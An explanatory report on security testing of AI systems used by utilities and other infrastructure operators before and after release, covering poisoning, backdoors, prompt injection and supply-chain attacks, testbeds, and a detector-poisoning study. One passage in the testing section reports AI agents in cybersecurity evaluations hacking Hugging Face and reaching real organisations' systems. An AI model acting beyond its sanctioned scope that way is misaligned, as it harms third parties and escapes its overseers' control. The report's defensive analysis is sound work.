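# Evaluating the security of AI systems in critical infrastructure before and after release

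## What does it mean to build AI into critical infrastructure?

Critical infrastructure means systems such as energy, water, transport, communications, health care and finance, whose disruption would seriously harm the public. The organisations that run these systems, such as electric utilities and water companies, are called operators. Many operators now use artificial intelligence (AI), some of it in offices and some close to the machinery that treats water or moves electricity. It ranges from small models that estimate when a pump will fail to assistants built on the kind of technology behind ChatGPT. Someone who wants to disrupt the service may therefore attack the AI.

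Computers have long made predictions for these industries, but machine-learning models, which derive their rules from data, are newer. The older categories in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) are statistical formulas and fixed control logic, which engineers write in advance. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote this voluntary guidance with eight partner agencies from the US and six other countries. Many machine-learning models are predictive, meaning they take in measurements and produce a forecast or a classification. A large language model is a machine-learning model that produces text in answer to a request, usually with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. An AI agent also takes actions, such as running other software.

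T&D World's trade-press report *Deloitte* describes an April 2026 survey by the consultancy Deloitte of executives at 60 investor-owned US utilities. All of the utilities were piloting or deploying traditional AI, 68% generative AI (the family that includes language models) and 38% AI agents. Because these figures combine trials with working systems, they are better evidence of wide interest than of how much of the grid depends on AI. The most mature uses were inspecting equipment, monitoring its condition, catching faults early and managing outages.

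### Operational technology, safety and security

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitor and control physical processes, such as the sensor that measures pressure in a gas pipe, the controller that opens a valve, and the screen on which staff watch both. Information technology (IT) handles office work such as email, billing and customer records. If billing software crashes, invoices go out late, whereas a wrong command in OT can overflow a tank or cut off a town's electricity.

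*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, lists the assumptions operators have traditionally relied on to secure OT: machines behave within known bounds, the operational network stays separate from others, procedures are stable, and people make decisions at a human pace. Large general-purpose AI makes all of these assumptions less reliable. Its outputs vary, it depends on outside components that the operator often cannot inspect, and it can act faster than staff can follow.

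Engineers in these industries also distinguish safety from security, two terms that AI researchers often blur. Safety here means functional safety, the protection of people, property and the environment that depends on equipment working correctly. Security means protecting information and computer systems so that they stay confidential, unaltered and available. Equipment that doses drinking water with chlorine, for example, is safe if a broken sensor cannot make it release a harmful dose, and secure if no outsider can change its settings. A plant can have either without the other. AI links the two, because someone who manipulates a model may bypass a safety measure without breaking any equipment. A model can also endanger safety without an attacker, by being wrong. CISA and its partners judge that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in OT, partly because they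 can make up plausible but false information.

### Where AI sits in a plant

Engineers commonly describe an industrial network with the Purdue model, which arranges the network's devices in levels from the physical process up to the head office. The agencies use the model to sort established and potential uses of AI. The table gives one of their examples for each level, treating the two business levels as one.

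| Level | What it contains | Example of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, and devices such as valves and motors that act on the physical process | Readings from the devices serve as training data for predictive models |
| 1: local controllers | Small industrial computers that regulate one process automatically | A lightweight, ready-trained model on the controller detects abnormal readings |
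| 2: local supervisory systems | Control software and screens through which staff oversee one process or production line | A model searches the control system's data for early signs of equipment trouble and alerts staff |
| 3: site-wide supervisory systems | Systems that support a whole site, including the "historian", a database of past measurements | A model predicts when equipment will need maintenance |
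| 4 and 5: business networks | Office IT for corporate processes and decisions | Language models and agents streamline business workflows |

Predictive models mostly belong to levels 0 to 3 and language models to levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data that the operator has exported from the OT network. This separation helps protect the plant, because a language model that receives a copy of past measurements and has no connection back into the plant cannot open a valve.

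This division describes typical practice, though, and developers are already designing systems that cross it. NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025) presents eGridGPT, an assistant for grid control room operators that combines language models with grid simulations to produce recommendations. Its intended uses include automating outage studies and sorting through alarms that arrive at 1,000 an hour, which are tasks for the supervisory systems rather than the head office. CISA also warns that some OT devices now come with AI built in by the supplier and may need an internet connection to function.

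### Systems that advise and systems that act

How much damage an AI system's error can do depends on the level at which the system runs and on whether it advises a person or acts on the process itself.

The California Independent System Operator, which runs the grid for about 80% of the state and part of Nevada, is testing Genie, a generative AI tool that helps with requests to take power lines or generators out of service for maintenance. The pilot with Genie's developer, the software company Open Access Technology International (OATI), was announced in July 2025 (Smart Energy International, *California ISO pilots OATI’s generative AI platform purpose-built for the energy industry*, 2025). *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, by Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, who work for the grid operator, explains how the tool is meant to work. When someone asks which requests could limit a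 certain transmission path tomorrow, the software retrieves relevant past requests and operating procedures, and the language model then bases its answer on them. The tool also flags anomalies in new requests and suggests next steps, but control-room staff make the final decision.

The tool could still cause harm. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan point out that the information in each request feeds market operations and reliability studies, and that inaccurate or incomplete entries can cause problems in real time. If the assistant overlooked a bad entry during desk work, the mistake could affect the grid. At the end of 2025, the organisation's chief executive still described the project as a pilot (Mainzer, 2025, *California ISO 2025 year in review*).

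Southern California Edison's system also advises, but on planning, which moves more slowly. According to its vendor, ThinkLabs AI (2026), the model learns from tens of thousands of simulated power flows and then checks what will happen when new customers connect to the grid. Engineers spend about six hours on each connection request, and the backlog stretches the wait for an answer to 30 to 35 days. The software can produce recommendations and an engineering report in under 90 seconds. These figures come from the vendor and cover one part of the network. People must still carry out the recommendations, which include adding batteries or rearranging circuits. Water utilities are at an earlier stage. Wastewater Digest's *Stantec to lead WRF project applying AI to wastewater operations* describes plans to pilot tools that would give staff real-time guidance at two treatment plants run by WSSC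 Water and Prince William Water.

At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, by contrast, several AI agents directly control the removal of acid gases from natural gas, according to Yokogawa (2025), the Japanese automation company that supplied them. The agents use reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error against a score, and are not based on language models. In Yokogawa's first results, the plant used 10% to 15% less steam and amine (the chemical that absorbs the acid gases) and about 5% less electricity, and it needed far less manual intervention by staff. The detailed evaluation was still under way at the time.

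Yokogawa promotes reduced manual intervention as a benefit, but security agencies consider it a risk. Five weeks after the company's announcement, CISA and its partners advised operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, since problems can escalate before staff notice them. The Fadhili design partly addresses this risk because the agents work through the plant's existing control system, which keeps its ordinary safety functions in place. Only tests at the plant could establish whether those functions would catch a harmful but permissible command.

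### How attackers can target the AI

Attackers can break into AI systems as they can other software, so passwords, encryption and access controls matter just as much. Attackers can also target the model itself or the data that goes into it.

Evasion means altering a model's inputs during use, but not the model itself, so that it gives a wrong output. For example, if someone tampered with the readings from a substation, a fault detector might classify a failing transformer as healthy.

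Poisoning corrupts the data a model learns from. If an intruder changes old records in a utility's historian, the database of its past operating data, and the utility then trains a demand forecasting model on them, the model's forecasts may be too low on certain evenings for as long as it stays in use, even after the intruder has gone. Poisoning can also happen by accident, when bad data enters the training set unnoticed.

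A backdoor is hidden behaviour, planted in a model, that appears only when a particular trigger is present. A water-quality model with a backdoor could detect contamination in every routine check and miss it only when a certain pattern appeared in the measurements. An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data or by tampering with the finished model.

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker places text in material that a language model reads, and the model follows it as an instruction because it receives instructions and documents as a single stream of text. At a utility, the text might be in a maintenance ticket or a supplier's manual and lead the model to leave a warning out of its summary.

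In a supply-chain compromise, the attacker gets in through something the AI depends on. Thapa and colleagues include training data, the model's learned parameters, software libraries, cloud services and update channels in the supply chain. Operators with no cables or pipes in common may still use the same model, so one tampered update could reach many of them at once.

A single incident can involve several of these at once. Thapa and colleagues imagine a company that runs transmission lines and uses a vendor's assistant to sort incidents and plan maintenance. An attacker corrupts either a model update or a source from which the assistant retrieves documents. The assistant then recommends an unsafe switching action that looks like normal procedure, and a tired employee under time pressure accepts it. Other tools reuse the same false information, which slows recovery. A specialist could classify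 parts of this as prompt injection, poisoning and supply-chain compromise. The researchers argue that these labels do not explain how a corrupted document became a problem for the whole system, because the explanation also involves the hurried employee and the shared data. This hypothetical case shows that human approval is a weaker safeguard than the phrase "advisory only" suggests.

### From release to commissioning to update

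Four parties help keep such a system secure. The developer trains the model. The vendor builds it into a product and often adapts it to the customer, sometimes with a separate integration firm. The operator runs the infrastructure, and the regulator oversees the operator on the public's behalf. One organisation may have more than one of these roles. Yokogawa, for example, developed its algorithm jointly with a Japanese university and also supplies the control system at Fadhili. A utility that trains its own model is both developer and operator. Each party can assess the AI at a different point and with different information.

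Release is the point at which a developer or vendor makes a model or product available to others. The developer of a general-purpose model knows better than anyone downstream what data went into it, how training went and which tests it failed. But the developer generally does not know that the model will be used for a task such as reading maintenance requests for a power grid.

During integration, the vendor connects the model to other software and to the customer's data. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* reports that, for the California pilot, OATI trained Genie's underlying models on the grid operator's past outages, internal dictionaries and operating procedures, then created artificial test cases to check them. The product runs in the vendor's own data centres, according to OATI's *Under the Hood of CAISOs AI Outage Management Pilot*. The vendor therefore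 knows what it added and what the software connects to. But if another company trained the underlying language model, the vendor may know little more about it than the customer does.

Commissioning is when the operator puts a released system into service at a site. The operator has information that no laboratory has, including the quirks of old equipment, the procedures staff actually follow on a night shift, and what they would do if the AI failed. In California, staff tested each of Genie's four agents separately before relying on them together, which makes it easier to trace an error to its source. The order was different at Fadhili because the agents had to learn that particular plant. Yokogawa built a simulator of the plant and trained and evaluated the agents there before connecting them to the control system in three phases. The agencies likewise advise testing a system on equipment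 that is not in service before using it in production.

At this point, the operator usually lacks the history of the model. CISA and its partners therefore urge operators to ask for it in their contracts. Their list includes an inventory of the software's components, where the model runs, a notice whenever the vendor discovers that the AI can give improper advice, and the ability to switch off AI features. Vendors are free to refuse these terms. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on the same gap. In the concept note *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, Sheh and Stanley (2026) announce a profile that should help operators turn their requirements into terms that developers and suppliers can act on.

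An AI system's behaviour can change after commissioning. A new version of the model, retraining or new documents for an assistant can each change it, and a vendor that hosts the model can make such updates without touching anything at the operator's site. Accuracy can also fall when the plant changes, a problem known as drift. If a water company replaces its pumps, for example, a model trained on data from the old ones may become less accurate, and the vendor may not know about the replacement. The agencies therefore advise continued monitoring once the system is in use. Some AI is never commissioned. It arrives inside a device that the operator bought for another reason, or an employee pastes a fault report into a public chatbot without asking, a habit that Thapa and colleagues call shadow AI.

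Regulators often know little about how utilities use AI. In September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered the state's utilities to report twice a year on what types of AI they use and how, with the first reports due within 60 days. Officials called it one of the first efforts of its kind in the country (WXXI News, *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*, 2026). In October, Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, was still petitioning his state's utility regulator for such an inventory. He knew that the utilities were using AI, but the extent was not public (WSHU, *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies*, 2026). Explaining what an AI system did may be harder than compiling an inventory. One expert told Utility Dive that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why (Wilden, *Utilities turn to AI to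 manage rising power demand — from AI*, 2026). This is one person's judgement, not a survey result. If it is right, a regulator who asked about a particular decision would often find that the operator had no record to provide.

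## Why assess the consequences both before and after release?

Assessing the consequences of an AI system means asking what could happen to the service and the public if the system is wrong or under attack, and how likely that is. Some damage to infrastructure is permanent, so the assessment has to start before the system can cause any. It also has to continue once the system is in use, because no test can fully reproduce the plant, staff and attackers the system will meet. The developer is responsible for the early assessment before release, and the operator is responsible for it before commissioning.

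### Harm that a later fix cannot undo

Many software companies release a product and correct faults as reports come in. This works if the faults do little harm or the harm is reversible. CISA and its partners point out that OT controls systems that can hurt people, such as those that deliver chemicals, operate dams or direct traffic. If a model opens a floodgate at the wrong moment, a fix issued that afternoon will not stop the water from reaching the houses downstream.

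Failures can also spread from one system to another. Thapa and colleagues describe one possible route, in which an attacker poisons a demand forecast, the grid operator schedules the wrong amount of generation, and protective relays (devices that disconnect equipment to prevent damage) then trip one after another until several systems are out. Physical failures often spread over hours, which gives staff time to respond, but failures that pass between automated systems could spread too fast for anyone to investigate. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) similarly concludes that, on a grid where AI agents relieve overloaded lines, a small amount of false data could lead a control centre to make decisions that start a cascade across national borders. That analysis assumes the agents are already in use, so it explains how such a cascade could happen but not how often one would.

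Installed systems are also hard to withdraw. Thapa and colleagues cite a workshop report's finding that some infrastructure must run constantly and that energy and water companies have few chances to take systems offline. CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills to run equipment by hand. An operator that discovers a serious flaw in the third year may therefore be less able to manage without the AI than it was on the first day.

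Rejecting an AI system is therefore cheapest before commissioning. CISA advises operators to ask at that point whether an established technology would meet the need. In an example from its guidance, a fictional operator wants 30 days' warning of generator failures. The operator writes down what could go wrong, such as replacing equipment too early, and sets conditions for the product. For example, false alarms must be rare, and data collection must not push network use above 80% of capacity.

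### What changes once the system is in use

Even a careful test shows only how a system behaves under particular conditions, and those conditions change. One result is drift, as when a demand forecasting model trained on ten mild winters is used in a severe one.

Users also do things that testers did not think of. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities that drew on more than 100 conference participants, gives the example of an AI system that consistently provided bomb-making instructions if the request was in Morse code. Researchers discovered this only after release. A more ordinary problem in a control room is that an employee who has seen the system be right for six months may trust it and stop checking its answers, whereas a tester's job is to check every one.

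Connecting a model to new systems can make a previously harmless error dangerous. In SC Media's *Trump executive order on AI calls for voluntary 30-day review period*, Diana Kelley, chief information security officer at the AI security company Noma Security, said that risks evolve after release, especially when a model gains access to company data, identity systems or infrastructure workflows. Testing a model as a writing assistant, for example, reveals little about what it will do with permission to issue maintenance orders.

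Attackers' methods also change. On November 30, 2026, CISA warned that intruders were using AI-driven attack tools against US government bodies and critical infrastructure. The agency said the tools exploit the same vulnerabilities as before, but let attackers reach more organisations and try a wider variety of routes (MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*). The FBI has also warned about AI-assisted campaigns, which it dates back to at least October (Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets*). Both warnings concern attacks on computer networks in general, not specifically on AI models, but they matter to anyone relying on an old assessment. Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, argues in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) that skilled attackers used to be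 scarce and concentrated on valuable targets, while software agents can examine everyone. If Roth is right, a small water company can no longer assume that it is too obscure to attract a careful attacker.

AI systems in general can perform differently in use than in tests. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, published on the OECD's AI policy site, cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, whose more than 100 expert contributors found that evaluations often fail to predict real-world performance. This happens because the scores are inflated or the test environment differs too much from the real one.

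Observing an AI system in use can improve the next test. Song and colleagues compare field tests of AI to drug trials, which may start small and controlled, then gradually widen to uncover side effects. A utility could similarly let a model advise on a single substation and record every case in which staff overruled it. Those cases would become test questions for the next version, so the developer would not have to guess which situations are difficult.

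### A worked example

The two assessments complement each other, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose that a utility's AI system has 10 flaws and that attackers have a 5% chance of exploiting each one in a given year. Each successful attack causes $2 million of damage immediately and another $0.5 million a day for the 20 days staff take to contain it.

Expected yearly loss = flaws × yearly chance that each is exploited × (immediate damage + daily damage × days to containment)

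Ten flaws, each with a 5% chance of leading to an attack in a given year, give an average of half an attack a year. An attack costs 2 + (0.5 × 20) = $12 million, so the expected loss is $6 million a year. Testing before release can reduce the number of flaws, and monitoring afterwards can shorten the time to containment. The middle column of the table shows the effect each would have. In the last column, an attack also costs $12 million, but all of the damage is immediate.

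| What the utility does | Expected yearly loss if damage grows daily | Expected yearly loss if all damage is immediate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | $6 million | $6 million |
| Halves the flaws to 5 | $3 million | $3 million |
| Cuts containment to 2 days | $1.5 million | $6 million |
| Does both | $0.75 million | $3 million |

Faster containment helps more than removing flaws if the damage grows daily, but if the damage is immediate, only removing flaws helps.

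The middle column also gives a reason not to do both. Halving the flaws saves $3 million on its own, but only $0.75 million if the utility can already contain an attack in two days. A utility with a small budget might reasonably choose only monitoring if it were sure its losses would always build up slowly. It can rarely be sure, because it does not know which flaws it has. An attacker might use one flaw to distort maintenance schedules for weeks and another to destroy a transformer in a second.

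The chance of attack can also change after the test. If new tools raised it from 5% to 10%, every figure in the table would double even though nobody had changed the system. The formula is also too simple in a way that overstates the benefit of testing, because it treats each flaw as a separate chance of a successful attack. An attacker who fails with one flaw may look for another, in which case removing half of the flaws would reduce successful attacks by less than half.

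The number of days to containment depends heavily on the operator. Thapa and colleagues count the time from the first unsafe behaviour until someone confirms that the danger is under control. In that time, staff have to notice an alert, check it, understand it, pass it to the right person, get approval and act. Approval may be the slow step. Roth told Help Net Security that an alert can arrive in seconds, but the decision to take a production system offline can still take an hour.

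Operators also differ widely in how well they detect intrusions. *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* (Bennet, 2026) describes two exercises in which CISA staff simulated attacks on infrastructure organisations at their request. At one organisation, the team took over several workstations and moved on to other systems, and the security staff never flagged it. At the other, staff caught and isolated the first intrusion. The exercises tested networks rather than AI, but the same staff would probably have to deal with a compromised model. A developer therefore cannot work out the containment time in its own laboratory.

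### Judging the whole system

Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical grid assistant that makes an unsafe switching recommendation because of a corrupted document, and a hurried employee accepts it. The scenario shows why good answers from a model are not enough. If an assessor had asked the model a thousand questions about switching and it had answered them all correctly from genuine manuals, it would have earned a high score. In the scenario, the model works in much the same way but relies on a false manual.

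The harm in this case does not require a broken component either. The researchers suggest that the employee's action could change protection settings or the assumptions used to schedule generation, and so strain neighbouring systems. To foresee that danger, an assessor would have to ask who can edit the documents, which other tools read them, whether the employee has any way to check the advice, and who may switch the assistant off. An operator can answer most of these questions before commissioning, but it can learn whether tired staff actually check the advice only by watching them work.

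Thapa and colleagues conclude that evaluators should judge the whole system of software, equipment, people and procedures, and whether it stays safe and recoverable when the AI is wrong or compromised. One of their reasons is that security researchers often assume they can inspect a model and repeat an experiment offline, while an operator may have a sealed vendor product, old equipment and a plant that cannot stop. A defence that needs full access to the model or frequent retraining may do well in a published experiment but be useless in such a plant. A digital signature can prove that a model came from the vendor unaltered, but not that it will behave safely in a particular plant.

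Song and colleagues note that system safety assessments, long established in flight control and nuclear reactor control, examine whether a critical system still functions despite human error, a malicious insider or a failed part. A developer cannot carry out such an assessment alone, because the plant and its staff are not in the laboratory. Tests of the model are still worth doing, since they are cheaper and can rule out a bad product before anyone connects it to other systems.

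The evidence for this position comes from a literature review. The researchers searched for work published between January 2015 and January 2026, screened 250 records and kept 226. They read these with 50 questions in mind, ten for each of five aspects of risk, and merged the answers into 21 categories. They describe the result as a qualitative synthesis that involved their own judgement, and acknowledge that a framework chosen in advance may favour findings that fit it.

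The review's sources covered the five aspects very unevenly: 157 were about new capabilities for attack and defence, 65 about ways into a system, 40 about who keeps control and 35 about organisations' ability to respond. Only 23, about a tenth of the collection, dealt with failures that spread from one system to another. A source could count towards more than one aspect. The researchers call the evidence on these cascades sparse and explain that they are difficult to observe. They caution that the counts reflect what has been published, not how often these things happen. The claim that AI will make failures spread further is therefore plausible but poorly tested. The argument for assessment before release does not depend on that claim, because a failure at a single dam or chemical plant can do irreversible harm.

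### Objections to assessment before release

Some security professionals object that review keeps useful tools from the people who defend infrastructure. Doc McConnell, head of policy at the security company Finite State, told SC Media that classified testing and early-access pilots would delay the most capable models from reaching defenders who could use them today, while attackers were already using whatever AI they could get. Security professionals raised the same concern in June 2026, when a US government order led the AI developer Anthropic to suspend two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In an open letter, 54 of them called it dangerous to take the best capabilities away from defenders without good reason (Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models*). The letter soon had 126 signatures. Edgard Capdevielle, head of the OT security company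 Nozomi Networks, argued that adversaries probably had models almost as powerful already, so the suspension held back only the defenders (SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*).

Many of these critics work for companies that sell security products, but their argument does not depend on who makes it. A delay does harm if attackers do not have to wait, and a longer delay does more. A bill now before the US Congress would allow 30 days for a review and up to 30 more, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. In the invented example, halving the flaws saved $3 million a year. A one-month delay would cancel out a year of that saving only if the AI system were worth more than $36 million a year to the utility. At a utility that can already contain attacks in two days, the threshold falls to $9 million. So the objection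 is strong for a tool that defends many networks during a wave of attacks, but much weaker for an assistant that saves engineers some paperwork.

The open letter is also weaker evidence against pre-release review than it may appear. It concerned a ban on models already on the market, and the signatories asked the government for an open, scientific and transparent process for assessing AI risks. Such a process could include pre-release review.

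Others would release the system first and patch it later. Most software improves this way, and the approach is especially attractive for AI that runs in a vendor's data centre, because the vendor can correct the model for every customer at once. If laboratory tests predict real performance poorly, the money spent on them might do more good in monitoring. The middle column of the table supports this view, since faster containment saved $4.5 million and fewer flaws saved only $3 million.

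But a patch can prevent damage only if it is installed in time. MeriTalk cites research by the security company Elastic in which attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the first infection. No vendor can diagnose a flaw, write a fix and test it in that time, and a utility may then have to wait for a maintenance window to install it. In the meantime, the utility can disconnect the AI if the plant can run without it.

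The suspension in June illustrates what can happen when a model is withdrawn after release. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) recounts that the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from providing the two models to any foreign person without a licence, and that the company concluded it had to shut them down for everyone. They were unavailable for 18 days. The government was worried that the models could help hackers, not responding to an AI failure inside a power station, but any customer that had built the models into its work still lost them suddenly. William Wright, head of Closed Door Security, told Infosecurity Magazine that such an abrupt cut-off would cause huge logistical problems for partners in critical industries. Rasser attributes the episode to the lack of a trusted process for evaluating such concerns, with remedies in proportion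 to the problem. If reviewers find a flaw before release, they can ask for a correction or a limited launch before anyone depends on the product.

A more fundamental doubt is whether anyone can foresee the consequences. Developers of general-purpose models do not know how customers will use them, and Song and colleagues concede that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful behaviour. The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma": early measures may prove unnecessary, but waiting for clear evidence may leave society unprepared or make it too late to act.

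An assessor can work out much of the damage without predicting the attack. For example, an engineer who knows a pump's maximum speed and a tank's volume can calculate the worst result of a wrong command, whether it comes from a poisoned model, a prompt injection or an honest mistake. The operator can then restrict what the AI may do. Thapa and colleagues call this bounded deployment and recommend it as the default for high-risk or irreversible actions.

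Engineers also have methods for estimating the probability of events that have never happened. Song and colleagues list several that the nuclear and aerospace industries use and that AI developers have not yet widely adopted. One is the event tree, which begins with a fault and follows what happens if each safeguard works or fails. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 1 in 100 of the grid assistant's recommendations is unsafe, that staff accept 1 in 10 of those, and that protective equipment fails to stop 1 in 50 of the resulting actions. Multiplying these rates gives one harmful event in 50,000 recommendations.

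The result depends on the assumption that the safeguards fail independently. During an emergency, staff might accept half of the unsafe recommendations. If earlier bad advice had also altered the protection settings, the equipment might miss 1 in 5 of those accepted. The same multiplication then gives one harmful event in 1,000 recommendations, 50 times as many as before. An assessor can draw this tree before commissioning and see that the figures for staff and equipment matter most, but the true values will come later, from records of what staff accepted and what the equipment stopped.

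## How are these systems tested before release, and what do the tests find?

A security test of an AI system imitates an attack under controlled conditions and measures the effect. CISA and its partners advise operators to start on infrastructure built for testing, move to more realistic equipment outside the live plant, and only then test in production. A vendor can follow the same order but needs a customer's plant for the last step.

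### From a threat model to a live trial

Testers first write a threat model, a statement of who might attack, what they can reach and what they want, and use it to decide which tests are worth running. For example, a utility might forecast electricity demand with weather data from an outside service. An attacker might alter that data without entering the utility's network, so testers should give the model false temperatures. If the likely attacker is an employee who can edit old records, testers should corrupt the training data instead. CISA recommends that security teams consult MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI, and the older ATT&CK catalogue, which covers attacks on ordinary computer networks.

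The threat model should also specify how much the attacker knows. White-box tests, in which the attacker can see the model's internal workings, are better for finding weaknesses. Black-box tests only let the attacker send inputs and observe the outputs, which is closer to what an outsider could do. Researchers usually also limit how far the attacker may change the data, because people would notice implausible values, such as a forecast of 60°C in January.

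The next step is low-fidelity simulation, in which software roughly imitates the plant. It is cheap, and fast enough that a developer can find a fault, fix it and test again on the same day. For example, *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model* (2026) searched for inputs that mislead a neural network that calculates how power flows through a grid. The simulated grid had only 14 buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect, while a real transmission grid can have thousands. The search found misleading inputs even though it kept customers' demand fixed, and worse ones probably exist. The experiment shows that the weakness is real, but not how much trouble it would cause a utility.

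An operator that buys a finished product may rely on the vendor to test it. CISA suggests asking how the vendor tested the product and whether the tests depended on particular operating systems or communication protocols. A product that worked in the vendor's laboratory may fail with a plant's 15-year-old controllers. The agencies also warn against exposing data from the live plant in a test environment.

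Testers then add real equipment, a setup called hardware in the loop. They might connect a protective relay to a computer that simulates the rest of the grid. The relay receives the signals it would get in a substation, and its responses change the simulation, but no customer can lose power. Timing problems often appear only at this step, because a simulation can pause until an AI model produces its output, but a real relay cannot. CISA lists delays and compatibility with other equipment among the things to test. Where physical effects do not matter, software copies of the controllers can speed up testing.

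The US national laboratory NLR follows a similar order in a project on AI for local power grids. The first phase includes algorithms, plans for a hardware testbed and a software environment for red teaming, in which people or programs test a system by playing the attacker. Tests with the hardware come in the second phase. In another project, NLR uses a test environment called the ARIES Cyber Range to red-team AI models that detect attacks on groups of small energy sources.

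The last step is a limited trial in production, perhaps at one pumping station, which exposes the model to broken sensors, odd maintenance schedules and other conditions the simulation's designers did not anticipate. The operator cannot safely attack a live water plant, so the trial mostly reveals ordinary faults, and evidence about attacks has to come from the earlier steps.

The tests themselves carry risks. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as the research groups METR and Redwood Research describe in Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained access to three organisations' real systems in similar tests. Anthropic explained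 in September that a misconfiguration had given models internet access although their instructions described an offline simulation.

### What testers measure

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve their goal. If 40 of 200 planted instructions change a model's output, the rate is 20%. Two products' rates are comparable only if testers made the same attempts on both and defined success in the same way. Otherwise, a vendor could lower its rate by including many weak attacks.

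For a model that detects attacks, the false-negative rate is the share of attacks it misses. A detector could reduce this to zero by sounding the alarm constantly, so testers also count false alarms. The F1 score combines both kinds of error in one number, from 0 (worst) to 1 (perfect):

F1 = (2 × attacks caught) ÷ (2 × attacks caught + false alarms + attacks missed)

A good F1 score in a test may not carry over to a plant, where attacks are much rarer. Suppose a detector catches 80% of the readings taken during attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of normal readings. The table applies these invented rates to 100,000 readings. In the middle column, 12% of the readings were taken during attacks, which is about the share in one widely used test dataset. In the last column, only 0.1% were.

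| | Test data | Plant |
|---|---|---|
| Attack readings | 12,000 | 100 |
| Attack readings caught | 9,600 | 80 |
| False alarms | 880 | 999 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 92% | 7% |
| F1 score | 0.85 | 0.14 |

The detector is equally capable in both cases, but 93% of its alarms at the plant would be false, and staff might soon ignore it. CISA therefore advises operators to compare the number of false alarms they expect with how often real problems occur.

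Time to detection is the time from the start of an attack to the first alarm. The false-negative rate is a poor guide to it. A detector that misses every fifth reading during an attack may still raise an alarm within seconds, while another with the same rate may detect every reading in four attacks and none in the fifth. This difference matters most in systems where an undetected attack does more damage every hour.

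### The Energy Department's testbeds

Few utilities have the staff to build such tests themselves. In April 2026, the US Energy Department's cybersecurity office and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory launched Mjölnir, a shared testbed for AI models used in energy operations, planning and grid management. According to the department's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026), users upload a model and choose from various simulated attacks. They can then see how likely the model is to behave incorrectly, act unsafely or reveal sensitive data, and how it performs when something has failed or an attacker has compromised it.

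Mjölnir measures how vulnerable a model is to manipulation and data leaks. Users can run the same tests on several models to see which is most robust and by how much. This could help a utility choose between two vendors whose own security tests are not comparable. But a utility that rents AI from a vendor's data centre may have no model to upload, and would then need the vendor to take part. The testbed also leaves out the plant's staff and procedures.

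In July, the U.S. Department of Energy announced Stormbreaker, a companion testbed for language models and agents. Conventional benchmarks give different models the same fixed set of tasks. *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) explains that language models and agents need a different kind of test because an agent's performance also depends on its instructions, its tools and the system it works in. Stormbreaker users can change one of these at a time and measure the effect, or make a task steadily harder until the model fails.

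*FLARE* (2026) tests language-model agents that restore power on a simulated feeder, the local network that carries electricity from a substation to customers. It scores them by regret, meaning how much worse their decisions are than the best available. Removing the agents' memory raised the average regret of one small model, Qwen 3B, by 0.514, but changed the results of four other models by less than 0.05. A utility that tested one model with memory and installed another without it could therefore get very different results from those in its test.

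The department appears to have published no scores from either testbed. Their launch means a utility can get help with testing, but it does not yet show how well the AI models in use on the grid withstand attack. The best numbers come from academic experiments, which usually test models and data that anyone can obtain.

### Corrupting the data behind a water-plant detector

Anomaly detectors warn staff when a plant behaves unusually. Many learn only from records of normal operation because plants have few records of attacks. If records of attacks get into the training data, through deliberate or accidental poisoning, the detector learns to treat attacks as normal.

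Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, measured the effect on 11 detectors. They used 449,919 readings from Secure Water Treatment, a research testbed, each with 44 measurements. About 12% of the readings came from periods when the testbed was under attack. The researchers corrupted the training data in three ways:

- They added randomly chosen attack readings and presented them as normal.
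- They added the attack readings that most resembled average normal operation.
- They added random noise to some of the normal readings.

The researchers added or altered a number of readings equal to 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the original training data. They ran every combination three times and tested the detectors only on data they had not corrupted. The table lists the detectors by their F1 score after clean training. The last column gives the largest fall in F1 under any of the 12 combinations of method and amount.

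| Detector | How it recognises unusual readings | F1, clean training | Attack readings missed, clean training | Largest fall in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | A neural network cannot reproduce the sequence of readings well | 0.881 | 20% | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor | Fewer training examples nearby than its neighbours have | 0.876 | 14% | 0.660 |
| Angle-based detection | Angles to nearby training examples | 0.874 | 20% | 0.674 |
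| Autoencoder | A neural network cannot reproduce the reading well | 0.867 | 20% | 0.302 |
| K-nearest neighbours | Distance to nearby training examples | 0.848 | 23% | 0.648 |
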